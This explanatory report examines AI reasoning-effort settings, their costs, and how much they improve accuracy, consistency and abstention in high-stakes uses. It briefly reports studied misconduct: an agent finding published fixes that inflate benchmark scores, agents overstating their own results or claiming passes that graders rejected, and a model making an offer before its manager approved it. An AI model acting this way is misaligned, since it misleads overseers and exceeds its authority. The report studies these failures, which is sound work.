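# Reliability or compute savings: setting AI reasoning models for law, finance and education

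## What do accuracy and efficiency settings change?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are often much longer than the answer itself. On a legal question, the model may try one reading of a clause, drop it and try another, whereas an ordinary language model starts its reply straight away. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, cautions that "reasoning" refers to this written trace and does not imply that the model reasons as people do. Many providers let customers turn the amount of reasoning up or down. Less reasoning is cheaper and faster but may also produce more wrong answers. In law, finance and education, a wrong answer can lose someone a case, a loan or a grade, so the people who build and run systems there need to know when the saving is acceptable.

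The approach became popular with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, followed about four months later with R1 and published its training recipe, which Raschka summarises. The model attempts mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, plus something for using the right format, but nothing for the intermediate steps. The model learned to write explanations, backtrack and correct itself using only these rewards. Software cannot check a legal argument or an essay in the same way, which is one reason to be cautious about applying results from mathematics to these domains.

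### What the extra steps cost

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word by the estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Providers charge one rate for the tokens a customer sends and a higher one, commonly five times as high, for the tokens the model writes. Reasoning tokens fall under the higher rate. OpenAI bills them as output although customers of its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) never see them, and it puts the usual range at a few hundred to tens of thousands per request. With rates per million tokens, the sum is:

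token charge = (input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

Cached input is text that the provider has already processed for an earlier request and charges less to reuse. OpenAI generally charges the same rates per token at every reasoning level of a given model, so a higher level costs more because it uses more tokens.

For a worked bill, take a test by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*. Willison sent Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same one-line request at each of its five effort levels: generate a picture, in code, of a pelican riding a bicycle. The current model in that line costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Willison's token counts at those prices give this:

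| Effort level | Output tokens | Time | Cost at Fable 5.2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 1,998 | 24 seconds | $0.08 |
| medium | 1,977 | 23 seconds | $0.08 |
| high | 2,612 | 30 seconds | $0.10 |
| xhigh | 36,767 | 7 min 51 s | $1.47 |
| max | 65,927 | 13 min 54 s | $2.64 |

The bottom row is 65,927 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000; the request itself adds a small fraction of a cent. Going from low to high costs about two cents more. The next step up multiplies the bill by fourteen, so the levels are nowhere near evenly spaced. At low and medium Willison found no reasoning text at all, which suggests that on this request the two lowest levels amounted to no reasoning. (Fable 5.2 may well write more or fewer tokens than its predecessor did.)

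*Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), a post on Anthropic's own site, gives an example closer to a legal or financial question than a drawing is. A question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, cost about $0.30 on Fable 5.1 at low effort and about $2.23 at max. Fable 5.2's rates are a fifth lower, which would reduce those figures to about $0.24 and $1.78. At the lower rates, running ten thousand such questions at max instead of low effort would cost roughly $15,400 more.

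The time a user spends waiting can cost more than the tokens. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, value that time at $33.54 an hour, the mean US wage. At that rate, the wait for Willison's max-effort pelican is worth $7.77, about three times the token charge. Their estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, which is roughly true for a lawyer waiting on a reply but far from true for a bank that processes files overnight.

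### The controls a designer has

There are six main ways to spend less on a question:

- An effort setting is a control with named levels, such as low, medium and high, that changes how much a model reasons and acts. It is a "behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" in the words of Anthropic's *Effort*, the company's documentation for the setting: at low effort the model still reasons about a hard problem, only less.
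- A token budget is a fixed limit on the reasoning tokens a model may spend on a question. OpenAI offers a near relative, a cap on all output with reasoning included, and a request that hits the cap can end in a charge and no visible answer.
- Early exit means stopping a model's reasoning before it ends by itself, because its provisional answer looks final.
- Choosing a smaller model lowers the price of each token. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list.
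- A cascade is a chain of models in which a cheap one answers first and passes on the cases it is unsure of.
- A decision model returns a probability for each of several given options (approve, refer, decline) instead of writing text.

Operators can save compute by lowering the effort setting or by using a smaller model, and Anthropic recommends trying lower effort first. A smaller model is less capable throughout, whereas lowering effort on a large model, according to Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control*, reduces the time for planning and verification but leaves the underlying ability in place. Martin's example is a coding benchmark on which Fable 5.1 at low effort matched the older Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. This is a vendor's evidence about its own products, and in legal or financial tasks the operator may be paying specifically for the planning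 and verification that lower effort reduces.

Some discounts don't change how much a model reasons. Anthropic halves the price of batched requests that can wait, and OpenAI takes 40% off eligible GPT-6.2 requests that may take up to eight hours. Cached input on Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. An exam board that marks scripts overnight, or a law firm that asks many questions about the same long contract, can cut its bill substantially this way. It seems sensible to take these savings before reducing the effort setting.

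### How developers build effort levels

A "medium" effort setting can mean quite different things in two models. Sun and colleagues collected the published methods, some of which developers disclose only in part. OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its openly downloadable model, to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. Alibaba's Qwen3 uses an external limit that interrupts the reasoning when its budget runs out. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained specialist versions under different length penalties and context windows, then distilled them by training one model on their outputs. Kimi K3's training penalises attempts that exceed a token budget for the given problem. Training for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling supplies a numerical effort value and penalises every token.

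A length penalty sets how much a model's accuracy must improve to justify using more tokens. In its simplest form, the training score for an attempt is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a small amount *c* for each token. Suppose *c* is 0.00001 at low effort. Another thousand tokens then lower the score by 0.01, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than one percentage point. At a higher effort level, *c* is smaller, so a smaller improvement justifies the same number of tokens. The developer fixes this trade-off during training, without knowing what later questions will be about. An operator who picks an effort level accepts the developer's choice of *c*, usually without being able to see it.

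Labels such as "medium" and "high" mean different things in different models, and even in different versions of the same model. Tencent's Hy4 Preview has just two settings, high and no reasoning, according to its published template (Willison, 2026). On GLM-5.2, the lowest level with any reasoning is called high. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stops at high, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen has a further level that used six times as many tokens on Willison's pelican test. *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote significantly fewer tokens at each level than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5 and tells customers to measure again. A firm's approval of "medium" for contract review therefore does not carry over when it upgrades the model.

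### What effort changes in an agent

An agent is a model that works in steps and calls tools such as a search engine, a database or a program. The effort setting controls what an agent does as well as how long it reasons. At lower levels, Anthropic's models make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one and act without first setting out a plan. According to Martin, a model with effort set too low may answer from the first search result instead of the third and skip a check it would normally run.

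Sun and colleagues measured the effect of effort settings on software tasks. On tasks that it solved at every level, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 14.7 model calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. Each call reprocesses the growing history of the job, so input charges also rose, from $0.17 to $0.60 per task. Claude Sonnet 5's verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 per task between its lowest and highest effort settings, on tasks that it passed at both. Switching reasoning off could also raise costs. GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and the job cost more than four times as much.

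GPT-5.6 Sol also looked up existing solutions more often at higher effort. It read the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. On a benchmark, this is a leak that inflates the high-effort score. Legal research is mostly finding existing authority, so the same habit might be worth paying for there. Overall, higher effort raises costs more consistently than it improves answers.

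### Who sets the level, and on what advice

The provider sets a default effort level, the operator who builds a product can override it in each request, and in some products the user can change it too. Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. An operator who upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying a level therefore gets medium effort instead of high. Users of Claude's own apps can adjust effort themselves, but higher effort uses up their allowance faster, so a busy solicitor near the limit has a reason to lower it. The borrowers, clients and students affected will usually have no say in the level.

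Anthropic advises starting Fable 5.2 at the high setting, which already provides most of the gain in capability, and going lower only where the customer's own tests show that quality holds. It reserves max for measuring the model's ceiling and for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter. OpenAI treats medium as the default for most workloads and recommends it "when quality and reliability matter". It suggests low for data analysis, drafting and customer support, high for hard or high-value work, and xhigh only where tests show a clear benefit. OpenAI also advises starting GPT-6.1 Terra at medium and going higher if the improvement is worth the time and tokens.

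Martin's September 2026 post warns against setting effort too low or too high. Too much effort can add cost and delay and even make the answer worse, because deliberation helps only "while there's still evidence to find". On Humanity's Last Exam, the last step up to max cost 46% more and raised the score by about half a point, which is within the benchmark's run-to-run noise. Martin recommends running the same test set at several effort levels and comparing the scores. If they stay flat, and the test is hard enough to show a difference, more effort isn't improving the answers.

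This advice is reasonable, but apart from OpenAI's mention of high-value tasks, it is based on difficulty, length and speed, and hardly at all on how much harm a mistake would do. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* suggests turning effort down for routing and extraction. OpenAI lists classification as a common use for no reasoning, where speed is critical and reasoning brings no benefit. Deciding whether to grant a loan or pass a candidate is also a form of classification, so an operator who chooses settings by task type could easily use the lowest reasoning setting for both.

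### Reliability and high stakes

Average accuracy is the share of answers a system gets right over a whole test. Reliability is how dependably the system is right, including its error rate, its consistency over repeated runs, and whether it signals when it may be wrong. Average accuracy can hide the last two. Sun and colleagues observe that "no user receives the expectation"; each user gets one run. Researchers often count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A model that answers a question correctly four times in five has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts, but only a 41% chance of succeeding in all four. If that model processes an applicant's file once, the chance of a wrong result is one in five, however the benchmark is scored.

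How well a system flags its doubtful answers can matter as much to a bank as its error rate. Suppose two systems each get 95 of 100 loan files right. The first flags ten files as doubtful, including all five it got wrong, so a loan officer can find every error by rereading those ten. The second flags none, so the officer has to reread all 100 files to find the five errors.

A use is high-stakes when an error does severe harm, is hard to undo, or is likely to go unnoticed. These conditions interact. An appeal can correct a wrong grade, but only if the student suspects the grade is wrong, so a reversible error becomes permanent when nobody notices it. An error that would do severe harm may only waste the reader's time if a competent reader always catches it.

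A low effort setting seems most worrying because its failures are hard to notice. Martin describes the typical failure as an answer that "looks finished" but rests on partial information. A reader can't tell from the answer that the model skipped, for example, the third search result. By contrast, when a request hits a hard output cap, OpenAI returns the status "incomplete", which an operator's software can catch.

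## Does more reasoning make answers more reliable?

On hard tasks, raising a model's effort level usually makes its answers more accurate on average. But although providers present effort levels as an ordered scale, a model can still get a case wrong at a higher level that it gets right at a lower one. The benefit to other parts of reliability, such as giving consistent answers and declining to answer when it should, is smaller and less certain.

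### Accuracy at different effort levels

Sun and colleagues ran eight models at almost every available effort level, leaving out max for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because it cost too much. They changed only the effort setting and kept the tasks, prompts and surrounding software the same. Two of their benchmarks consist of single questions. AIME 2026 has 30 competition mathematics problems, with ten attempts at each, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, with four attempts at each. The other two benchmarks test agents, using 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 software repairs drawn from SWE-Bench Pro. None of this is legal, financial or educational work, so the results are only a guide to what might happen in those fields.

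The table gives accuracy for four of the models, from the lowest level with any reasoning to the highest level tested.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 81.8% → 90.0% | 49.4% → 70.8% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7% → 97.0% | 86.1% → 89.8% | 65.2% → 74.2% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 91.0% → 93.1% | 76.4% → 82.0% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
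| Kimi K3 | 65.7% → 90.7% | 84.2% → 94.3% | 77.5% → 73.0% | 54.5% → 70.5% |

Most of these scores rise with more reasoning, and the gains are largest where scores at low effort left the most room for improvement. Luna, the weakest of the three OpenAI models, gained 21 points on AIME, while Sol, which was nearly perfect at low effort, gained three. But Kimi K3 did worse on Terminal-Bench at max than at low, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 56.8% to 50.0% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. That version of SWE-Bench Pro has only 44 tasks, which gives each score a margin of error of about 14 points, so Sonnet's seven-point fall is only weak evidence of a real decline.

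The correction to SWE-Bench Pro matters more. In the original version, Sol's score rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at xhigh, but at higher effort it often looked up the official fix. When Sun and colleagues removed the project's history and restricted network access, Sol scored 59.1% at both levels, so the gain from effort disappeared, though the sample was small. All eight models scored lower at their highest effort level in the corrected version than in the original. A buyer reading a chart of accuracy against effort should therefore ask whether the extra effort went into solving the problem or finding a published solution.

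### Cases that higher effort loses

A model's average score can rise with more effort even when it misses some cases that it solved at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at xhigh that it had missed at high, but missed eight that it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. Each of the eight models missed at least one Terminal-Bench task at its highest level that it had solved at its lowest. On GPQA, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium than at low, even though it failed all four attempts at medium on five questions that it had solved at low.

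Chance, rather than more reasoning, may explain why those particular answers got worse, because the researchers ran each agent task only once per level. If a model has an 80% chance of success on a task at both levels, the chance that it succeeds at the lower level and fails at the higher one is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Over 89 such tasks, we'd expect about 14 apparent losses and 14 apparent gains even if effort made no difference.

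To check this, Sun and colleagues analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Losses still appeared at every step for every model. Between high and xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost twelve, so its total fell from 90 to 85. But the researchers say the losses occurred at rates comparable to chance, so they don't claim that higher effort lowers the probability of success on any given task.

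If luck decides a good share of outcomes, more reasoning improves the odds of a correct answer but does not guarantee one in any single case. The extra checking that comes with higher effort does not remove this uncertainty. In one Terminal-Bench task, Sol reported in its highest-effort run that its output met a numerical requirement, but the grading software rejected it, while the low-effort run passed. Sonnet 5 performed more verification steps at higher effort even on tasks that it failed at both the lowest and highest settings.

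### Paying more for the same answer

Costs rise much more dependably than accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that the highest effort level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model solved at every level, where extra effort could not have added a success. The increase for agents was often smaller, at about 2.5 times for Sol and three times for Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench, and 4.5 times for Sol on the original SWE-Bench Pro (from $0.27 to $1.24 a task). An operator can't tell beforehand which tasks are this easy, because they are identified only after every setting has solved them.

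Sun and colleagues found that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like an upper limit, so a model told to work hard tends to use extra computation even on easy problems, where it could have stopped early.

Switching reasoning off altogether isn't a dependable saving either. GPT-5.6 Luna's extra steps without reasoning raised its input charges from $0.0021 to $0.0258 per task, which outweighed everything it saved on reasoning tokens. On single questions there are no extra steps to pay for, but accuracy can collapse: Luna scored 25.3% on AIME with reasoning off and 75.7% at low. Claude Sonnet 5 went the other way, with 79.7% when off and 72.3% at low, though the margins of error overlap. (A model with no separate reasoning can still write out its working in the visible answer, which may explain some of this.)

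### Overthinking in older and newer models

Researchers call reasoning "overthinking" when it makes an answer longer without making it better, and sometimes makes it worse. Much of the evidence comes from models that are now old. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 kinds of elementary problem, such as sorting a list or finding an average. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 78.9% right with about 380 tokens per answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version trained to reason, got 69.5% right with about 6,800, or 18 times as many. GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier o-series models were no more accurate on these problems at high effort than at low effort.

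A hard limit on output is a risky way to fix overthinking. In the same work, when the researchers capped output at 1,024 tokens, the accuracy of reasoning models fell sharply, in one case from 72% to 44%. A model trained to reason at length before answering may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. Long reasoning can be wasteful on average and still be necessary for such a model to answer at all.

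For agents, the most cited result comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared two effort settings on each of four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, across nine benchmarks in web navigation, coding, science and customer service. More effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, benchmark and agent software. The abstract overstates this as higher effort reducing accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. "High" effort for the Anthropic models was also a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, while Fable 5.1 at its max setting wrote about sixteen times that many to draw one pelican. The result is therefore poor evidence about how current models perform at their top settings.

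Results from 2026 are more favourable to higher effort, though still mixed. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on episodes of five tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of episodes at low effort and all of them at high effort. In a harder condition called drift, its completion rate rose from 10% to 90%. Gemini used nearly the same number of tokens at every effort level, so a bank or law firm that lowered effort on a task like this would get many more failures without saving money.

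Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, found smaller gains on tasks that test how an agent works with others. High effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. Kimi wrote more tokens at high effort but used fewer tools, so it read less of the shared workspace and missed problems there.

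The gains in that study also depended on what the task required. At higher effort, the models took the initiative more often, but they also gave way more easily to a teammate who pressed for a worse deal. Claude Opus 5.5 gave way in 90% of runs at its default setting and 96% at high effort. The deals usually kept most of their joint value, so the harm was limited. Still, a company should not assume that a higher setting makes a model firmer in negotiations.

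### Consistency over repeated runs

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model would give the same result if it handled the same file again. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency in current models by running every task three times with each model at each effort level. Its 100 tasks cover 60 occupations. In each task, an agent spends a simulated working day in an office job, with other models playing its colleagues, and passes only if it meets every requirement. The work is technically simple, and the hard part is knowing what the agent may decide, promise or disclose.

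| Model and effort | Solved in all three runs | Solved in some | Solved in none | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 40.2% | 29.3% | 30.4% | $0.43 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 50.0% | 34.0% | 16.0% | $2.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, low | 34% | 31% | 35% | $1.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 36% | 45% | 19% | $7.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 7.3% | 30.2% | 62.5% | $0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 24.0% | 47.0% | 29.0% | $2.55 |
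| GPT-6 Astra, low | 30% | 27% | 43% | $1.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 40% | 21% | 39% | $7.33 |

Fable 5.2 cost seven times as much at max as at low, and the share of tasks it never solved fell by nearly half. But almost all of those tasks moved into the middle column, which counts tasks solved in some runs but not others. The share it solved every time rose by only two points. Astra 6.2 and Opus 5.5 also had more mixed results at max, but their shares of tasks solved every time rose more. GPT-6 Astra was the only one of the four with fewer mixed results at the higher setting. Of the nine models tested at two levels, only Opus 5.5 had a statistically clear rise in tasks solved all three times.

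A higher share of mixed results isn't bad in itself. A model that always fails a task is consistent but useless for that task. If more reasoning raises the chance of success from near zero to one half, the results vary more but the user is better off. On a single run, Fable's success rate rose from 48.7% to 57.3%, although a difference of that size could be chance.

The variation is a problem for testing. When Fable ran the same task twice, the runs agreed 79% of the time at low effort and 70% at max. So a firm that tries a contract question once at max and likes the answer has learned less about the next run than it would have at low. It needs to repeat its tests before relying on the higher setting.

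The tasks were also harder than typical office work because Barres and colleagues kept only those that at least one of four models had failed during development. The share of mixed results on routine files could therefore be much lower. Their automated grader tended to be lenient, so the true rates of dependable success would be somewhat lower.

Across the nine models, the higher effort setting cut failures to do something required by 30%, but failures to refrain from something forbidden by only 10%. In two of three runs, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. Going by these figures, more reasoning would be a weak safeguard against a forbidden act such as disclosing a law firm client's confidence.

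Choosing a different model can also matter more than raising effort. GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort averaged six reasoning tokens per run and succeeded in 55.1% of single runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort averaged 41,299 tokens and succeeded in 55.3%.

### When false alarms must be rare

Some systems sort cases into two groups, such as honest and dishonest, or safe and unsafe. Their operators often care less about overall accuracy than about how many real problems the system catches without raising many false alarms. Recall is the share of real problems that the system catches, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that are wrongly flagged. A model scores each case, and the operator flags everything above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both measures.

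Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested how reasoning affects a model's ability to detect unsafe text, and answers that a source document does not support, when the threshold allows at most 1% false positives. Reasoning generally raised overall accuracy, by up to 11.1% for models specially trained on the task. But at the strict threshold, a specially trained safety model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

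To see what this means, imagine an exam board that screens 10,000 honest essays and 100 dishonest ones, and suppose that its model behaves like that safety filter:

- With reasoning and the model's usual threshold, it catches 77 of the dishonest essays but wrongly flags 1,530 honest students.
- With reasoning and a threshold that limits wrongly flagged students to 100, it catches 14 dishonest essays.
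- Without reasoning and with the same limit of 100, it catches 40.

The board would prefer the model without reasoning if it could tolerate at most 100 false accusations. It could easily pick the wrong model if it compared only accuracy.

The cause seems to be overconfidence. Without reasoning, the model gave many cases middling scores, and its errors tended to score lower than its correct alarms. With reasoning, nearly all scores moved close to zero or one, including the wrong ones. In one example from Chegini and colleagues, a model rated a harmless text 9% likely to be unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% likely by the end. An operator who sets the threshold high enough to exclude errors like this will also exclude most of the real problems.

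Reasoning can also help a model catch unsupported answers. On a set of questions about COVID-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B already made few false alarms, and at the strict threshold it caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from both modes raised this to 79.2%, but that requires running the model twice, so it improves reliability without saving compute.

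How the operator obtains the score also matters. The main results use the probability that the model assigns to each label. When the researchers instead asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number, reasoning raised average recall on the safety tasks from 10.0% to 15.5%. But the label probabilities gave higher recall in both modes, at 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it.

All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small by current standards. Newer models may behave differently, and I don't expect the exact figures to carry over. But operators can easily repeat the test by setting the rate of false alarms they can tolerate, then comparing recall at that rate with reasoning on and off.

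### Knowing when not to answer

A dependable system also has to recognise questions it can't answer and abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention, including some with missing details, false premises or outdated information. A legal question that relies on a repealed statute would be one example. Training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is concentrated.

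DeepSeek's reward for R1 suggests one possible reason. It was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If declining to answer also earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than declining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) gives evidence consistent with this. Reasoning models often failed to decline problems even when their internal states indicated that the problems had no solution. If this explanation is right, the failure to decline comes at least partly from what training rewards, and developers could correct it.

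These results also come from 2025 models. They compare models with and without reasoning training, rather than low and high effort on one model. An operator therefore can't infer that lowering effort will make a model more likely to answer "I don't know".

In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), coding agents built statistical models and reported how well those models performed. On one measure, Claude Code's reports were too optimistic in 83% of runs and those of OpenAI's Codex in about half, with no sign of improvement as effort rose. The agents checked their work in different ways, so the comparison is rough. The results still suggest that a bank shouldn't treat a high-effort agent's confidence in its own credit model as a substitute for testing that model.

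Models can also abstain too often. Kapoor and colleagues found that an instruction not to guess led Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold answers even when it had found the right information. They also note that benchmarks for web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks a user's card details. An operator therefore can't tell from accuracy alone which of these failures a higher reasoning setting has reduced.

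### What this means for a single case

Suppose a bank processes 100,000 files, and higher effort raises accuracy from 90% to 93%. The bank can expect 3,000 fewer errors. If errors fell on files at random at both settings, higher effort would correct about 9,300 files that were wrong at low effort and introduce errors in about 6,300 that were right. In practice, errors cluster in the hard files, so fewer files would change in either direction, but some would.

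The bank has a good reason to pay for the higher setting if 3,000 errors cost more than the extra compute. But an applicant whose file went wrong can't know whether the cheaper setting would have got it right, and usually the bank can't either. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a "credence good", the economists' term for a service, such as some car repairs, whose value the buyer can't judge even after receiving it. The bank can't tell from a correct answer whether the extra reasoning was necessary, or from a wrong one whether still more would have helped. The evidence supports paying for more reasoning to lower the error rate over many hard cases, but more reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer in any one of them.

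## How costly must an error be before saving compute is a mistake?

Higher reasoning effort adds cents or dollars to the cost of a query, while a wrong answer about a contract, a loan or an exam script can cost far more. An operator can compare the two by estimating what it would pay to avoid one error. On hard mathematics problems in a 2025 test, more reasoning was worthwhile if an error cost more than about 14 cents. That threshold can exceed $100 when the extra reasoning is expensive and prevents few errors.

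### What a query costs

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add up everything that a query costs the organisation running the model:

cost of a query = C + (price of latency × delay) + (price of error, if the answer is wrong) + (price of abstention, if the model declines)

C is the charge for tokens. The price of error is the amount the organisation would pay to avoid one wrong answer. The price of latency is what it would pay to get an answer one second sooner. The price of abstention is what it would pay to avoid getting no answer, which is often the cost of having a person do the work.

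The price of an error or a delay depends on the use. For a hospital that uses a model to write medical notes, Zellinger and Thomson suggest more than $100 per error but only about $1 per minute of delay. An online shop might lose $1 per search error, but it loses customers if results take even a tenth of a second longer.

By the same formula, answering is cheaper on average than declining when the chance of error times the cost of an error is less than the cost of declining. If a wrong answer costs a law firm $200 and passing the question to a solicitor costs $30, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 15%. If a wrong answer costs $2,000, the limit falls to 1.5%. This rule works only if the model's stated confidence is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the answers are right.

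### The break-even rule

Suppose an operator is choosing between a cheaper setting and one with more reasoning. Leaving delay and abstention aside, the average cost of each is its token charge plus its error rate times the price of error. More reasoning is worth buying when the price of error exceeds:

break-even price = added cost per query ÷ drop in error rate

If more reasoning adds 20 cents per query and lowers the error rate from 6% to 4%, it breaks even when an error costs $0.20 ÷ 0.02, or $10. Over 100 queries, the operator pays $20 more and avoids two errors. If each error would have cost $50, the operator saves $80 overall.

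Delay raises the error cost at which the higher setting breaks even. Suppose that setting also takes 30 seconds longer and someone is waiting for the answer. At the $33.54 an hour that Sun and colleagues use, the wait costs 28 cents, which brings the added cost to 48 cents and the break-even error cost to $24. If the files run overnight and no one is waiting, the break-even stays at $10. In one comparison of settings for GPT-5.6 Terra on command-line tasks, waiting made up over 80% of the total estimated cost at every setting.

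If more reasoning doesn't lower the error rate at all, no price of error is high enough to justify it.

### The test on mathematics problems

Zellinger and Thomson applied their framework to MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems rated 1 to 5 for difficulty. They drew 500 problems with numerical answers from each of levels 1, 3 and 5. They tested three reasoning models (DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B) and three models without reasoning training (GPT-4.1 and two of Meta's Llama models), and prompted all six to work step by step.

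In a study included in Zellinger's doctoral thesis, *White Elephants and Cash Cows* (2026), reasoning models got 2.8% to 5.8% of the hardest problems wrong, while the other models got 22.0% to 30.6% wrong. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per problem. Assuming delay cost nothing, they were still the better choice on average once an error cost more than $0.14 on the hardest problems or $0.20 on medium-difficulty ones. Reasoning lowered the average error rate on the hardest problems by about 21 percentage points, so the $0.14 threshold implies an added cost of roughly three cents per problem.

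The paper's abstract gives a much lower threshold of $0.01. The July 2025 paper and the 2026 thesis both contain $0.01 and $0.20, so the difference isn't a correction from one version to the next. The higher figures are safer to use because they come from the plotted results.

The paper is also inconsistent about delay. When delay is priced at $10 per minute, the threshold price of an error is $10 in the introduction but $100 in the results section. The researchers tested error prices that rise by factors of ten, which may explain the gap. If reasoning took one minute longer, for example, the break-even price would be about $47, which is between the tested prices of $10 and $100.

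They also compared Qwen3 on its own with cascades that started with one of the models without reasoning training. Qwen3 alone was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. That threshold rose to $10 when delay cost 50 cents a minute, and to $1,000 when delay cost $10 a minute. The exception was the cascade starting with Llama 3.1 405B. It beat Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, even when an error cost $10,000. Llama had the highest error rate of the six models but was unusually good at detecting its own mistakes, although it also graded all the answers, which may have slightly inflated its results. A cascade's value therefore depends heavily on how well the first model detects its own mistakes.

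Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organisations automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available, because errors cost so much more than compute. The experiment supports this for choosing reasoning over no reasoning on hard mathematics. It is weaker evidence for choosing max over high effort, where the drop in errors may be far smaller than 21 points. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and some may have been trained on the problems.

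### Break-even prices for newer models

Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, tested newer models on the 30 AIME 2026 problems. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at an average of 2.3 cents per problem, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. Claude Fable 5 therefore costs 19.3 cents more per problem and lowers the error rate by 6.7 percentage points, so it is worth the extra money if an error costs more than $2.89.

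The table shows this alongside the MATH result and two comparisons based on the figures given earlier from Martin's post and the office-work benchmark by Barres and colleagues.

| Change | Added cost | Drop in error rate | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning to reasoning, hardest MATH problems (Zellinger) | about $0.03 | 21 points | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra to Claude Fable 5, AIME 2026 (Moon) | $0.19 | 6.7 points | $2.89 |
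| Claude Fable 5.2, low to max, office tasks (Barres and colleagues) | $6.49 | 8.6 points | $75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, last step up to max, Humanity's Last Exam (Martin) | about $0.70 | about 0.5 points | about $140 |

Losing a case or wrongly refusing a mortgage still costs far more than a threshold of $75 or $140, while an error that a clerk can fix in five minutes costs far less. The last step up in effort can also be much worse value than the earlier ones, so an operator should calculate a break-even price for each step, not just for the jump from lowest to highest.

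All these prices are uncertain because the drop in error rate is hard to measure. The last two drops in the table could be due to chance. With only 30 problems, Terra's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 99%. If Fable made no errors, that range would put the break-even price between about $0.87 and $24.

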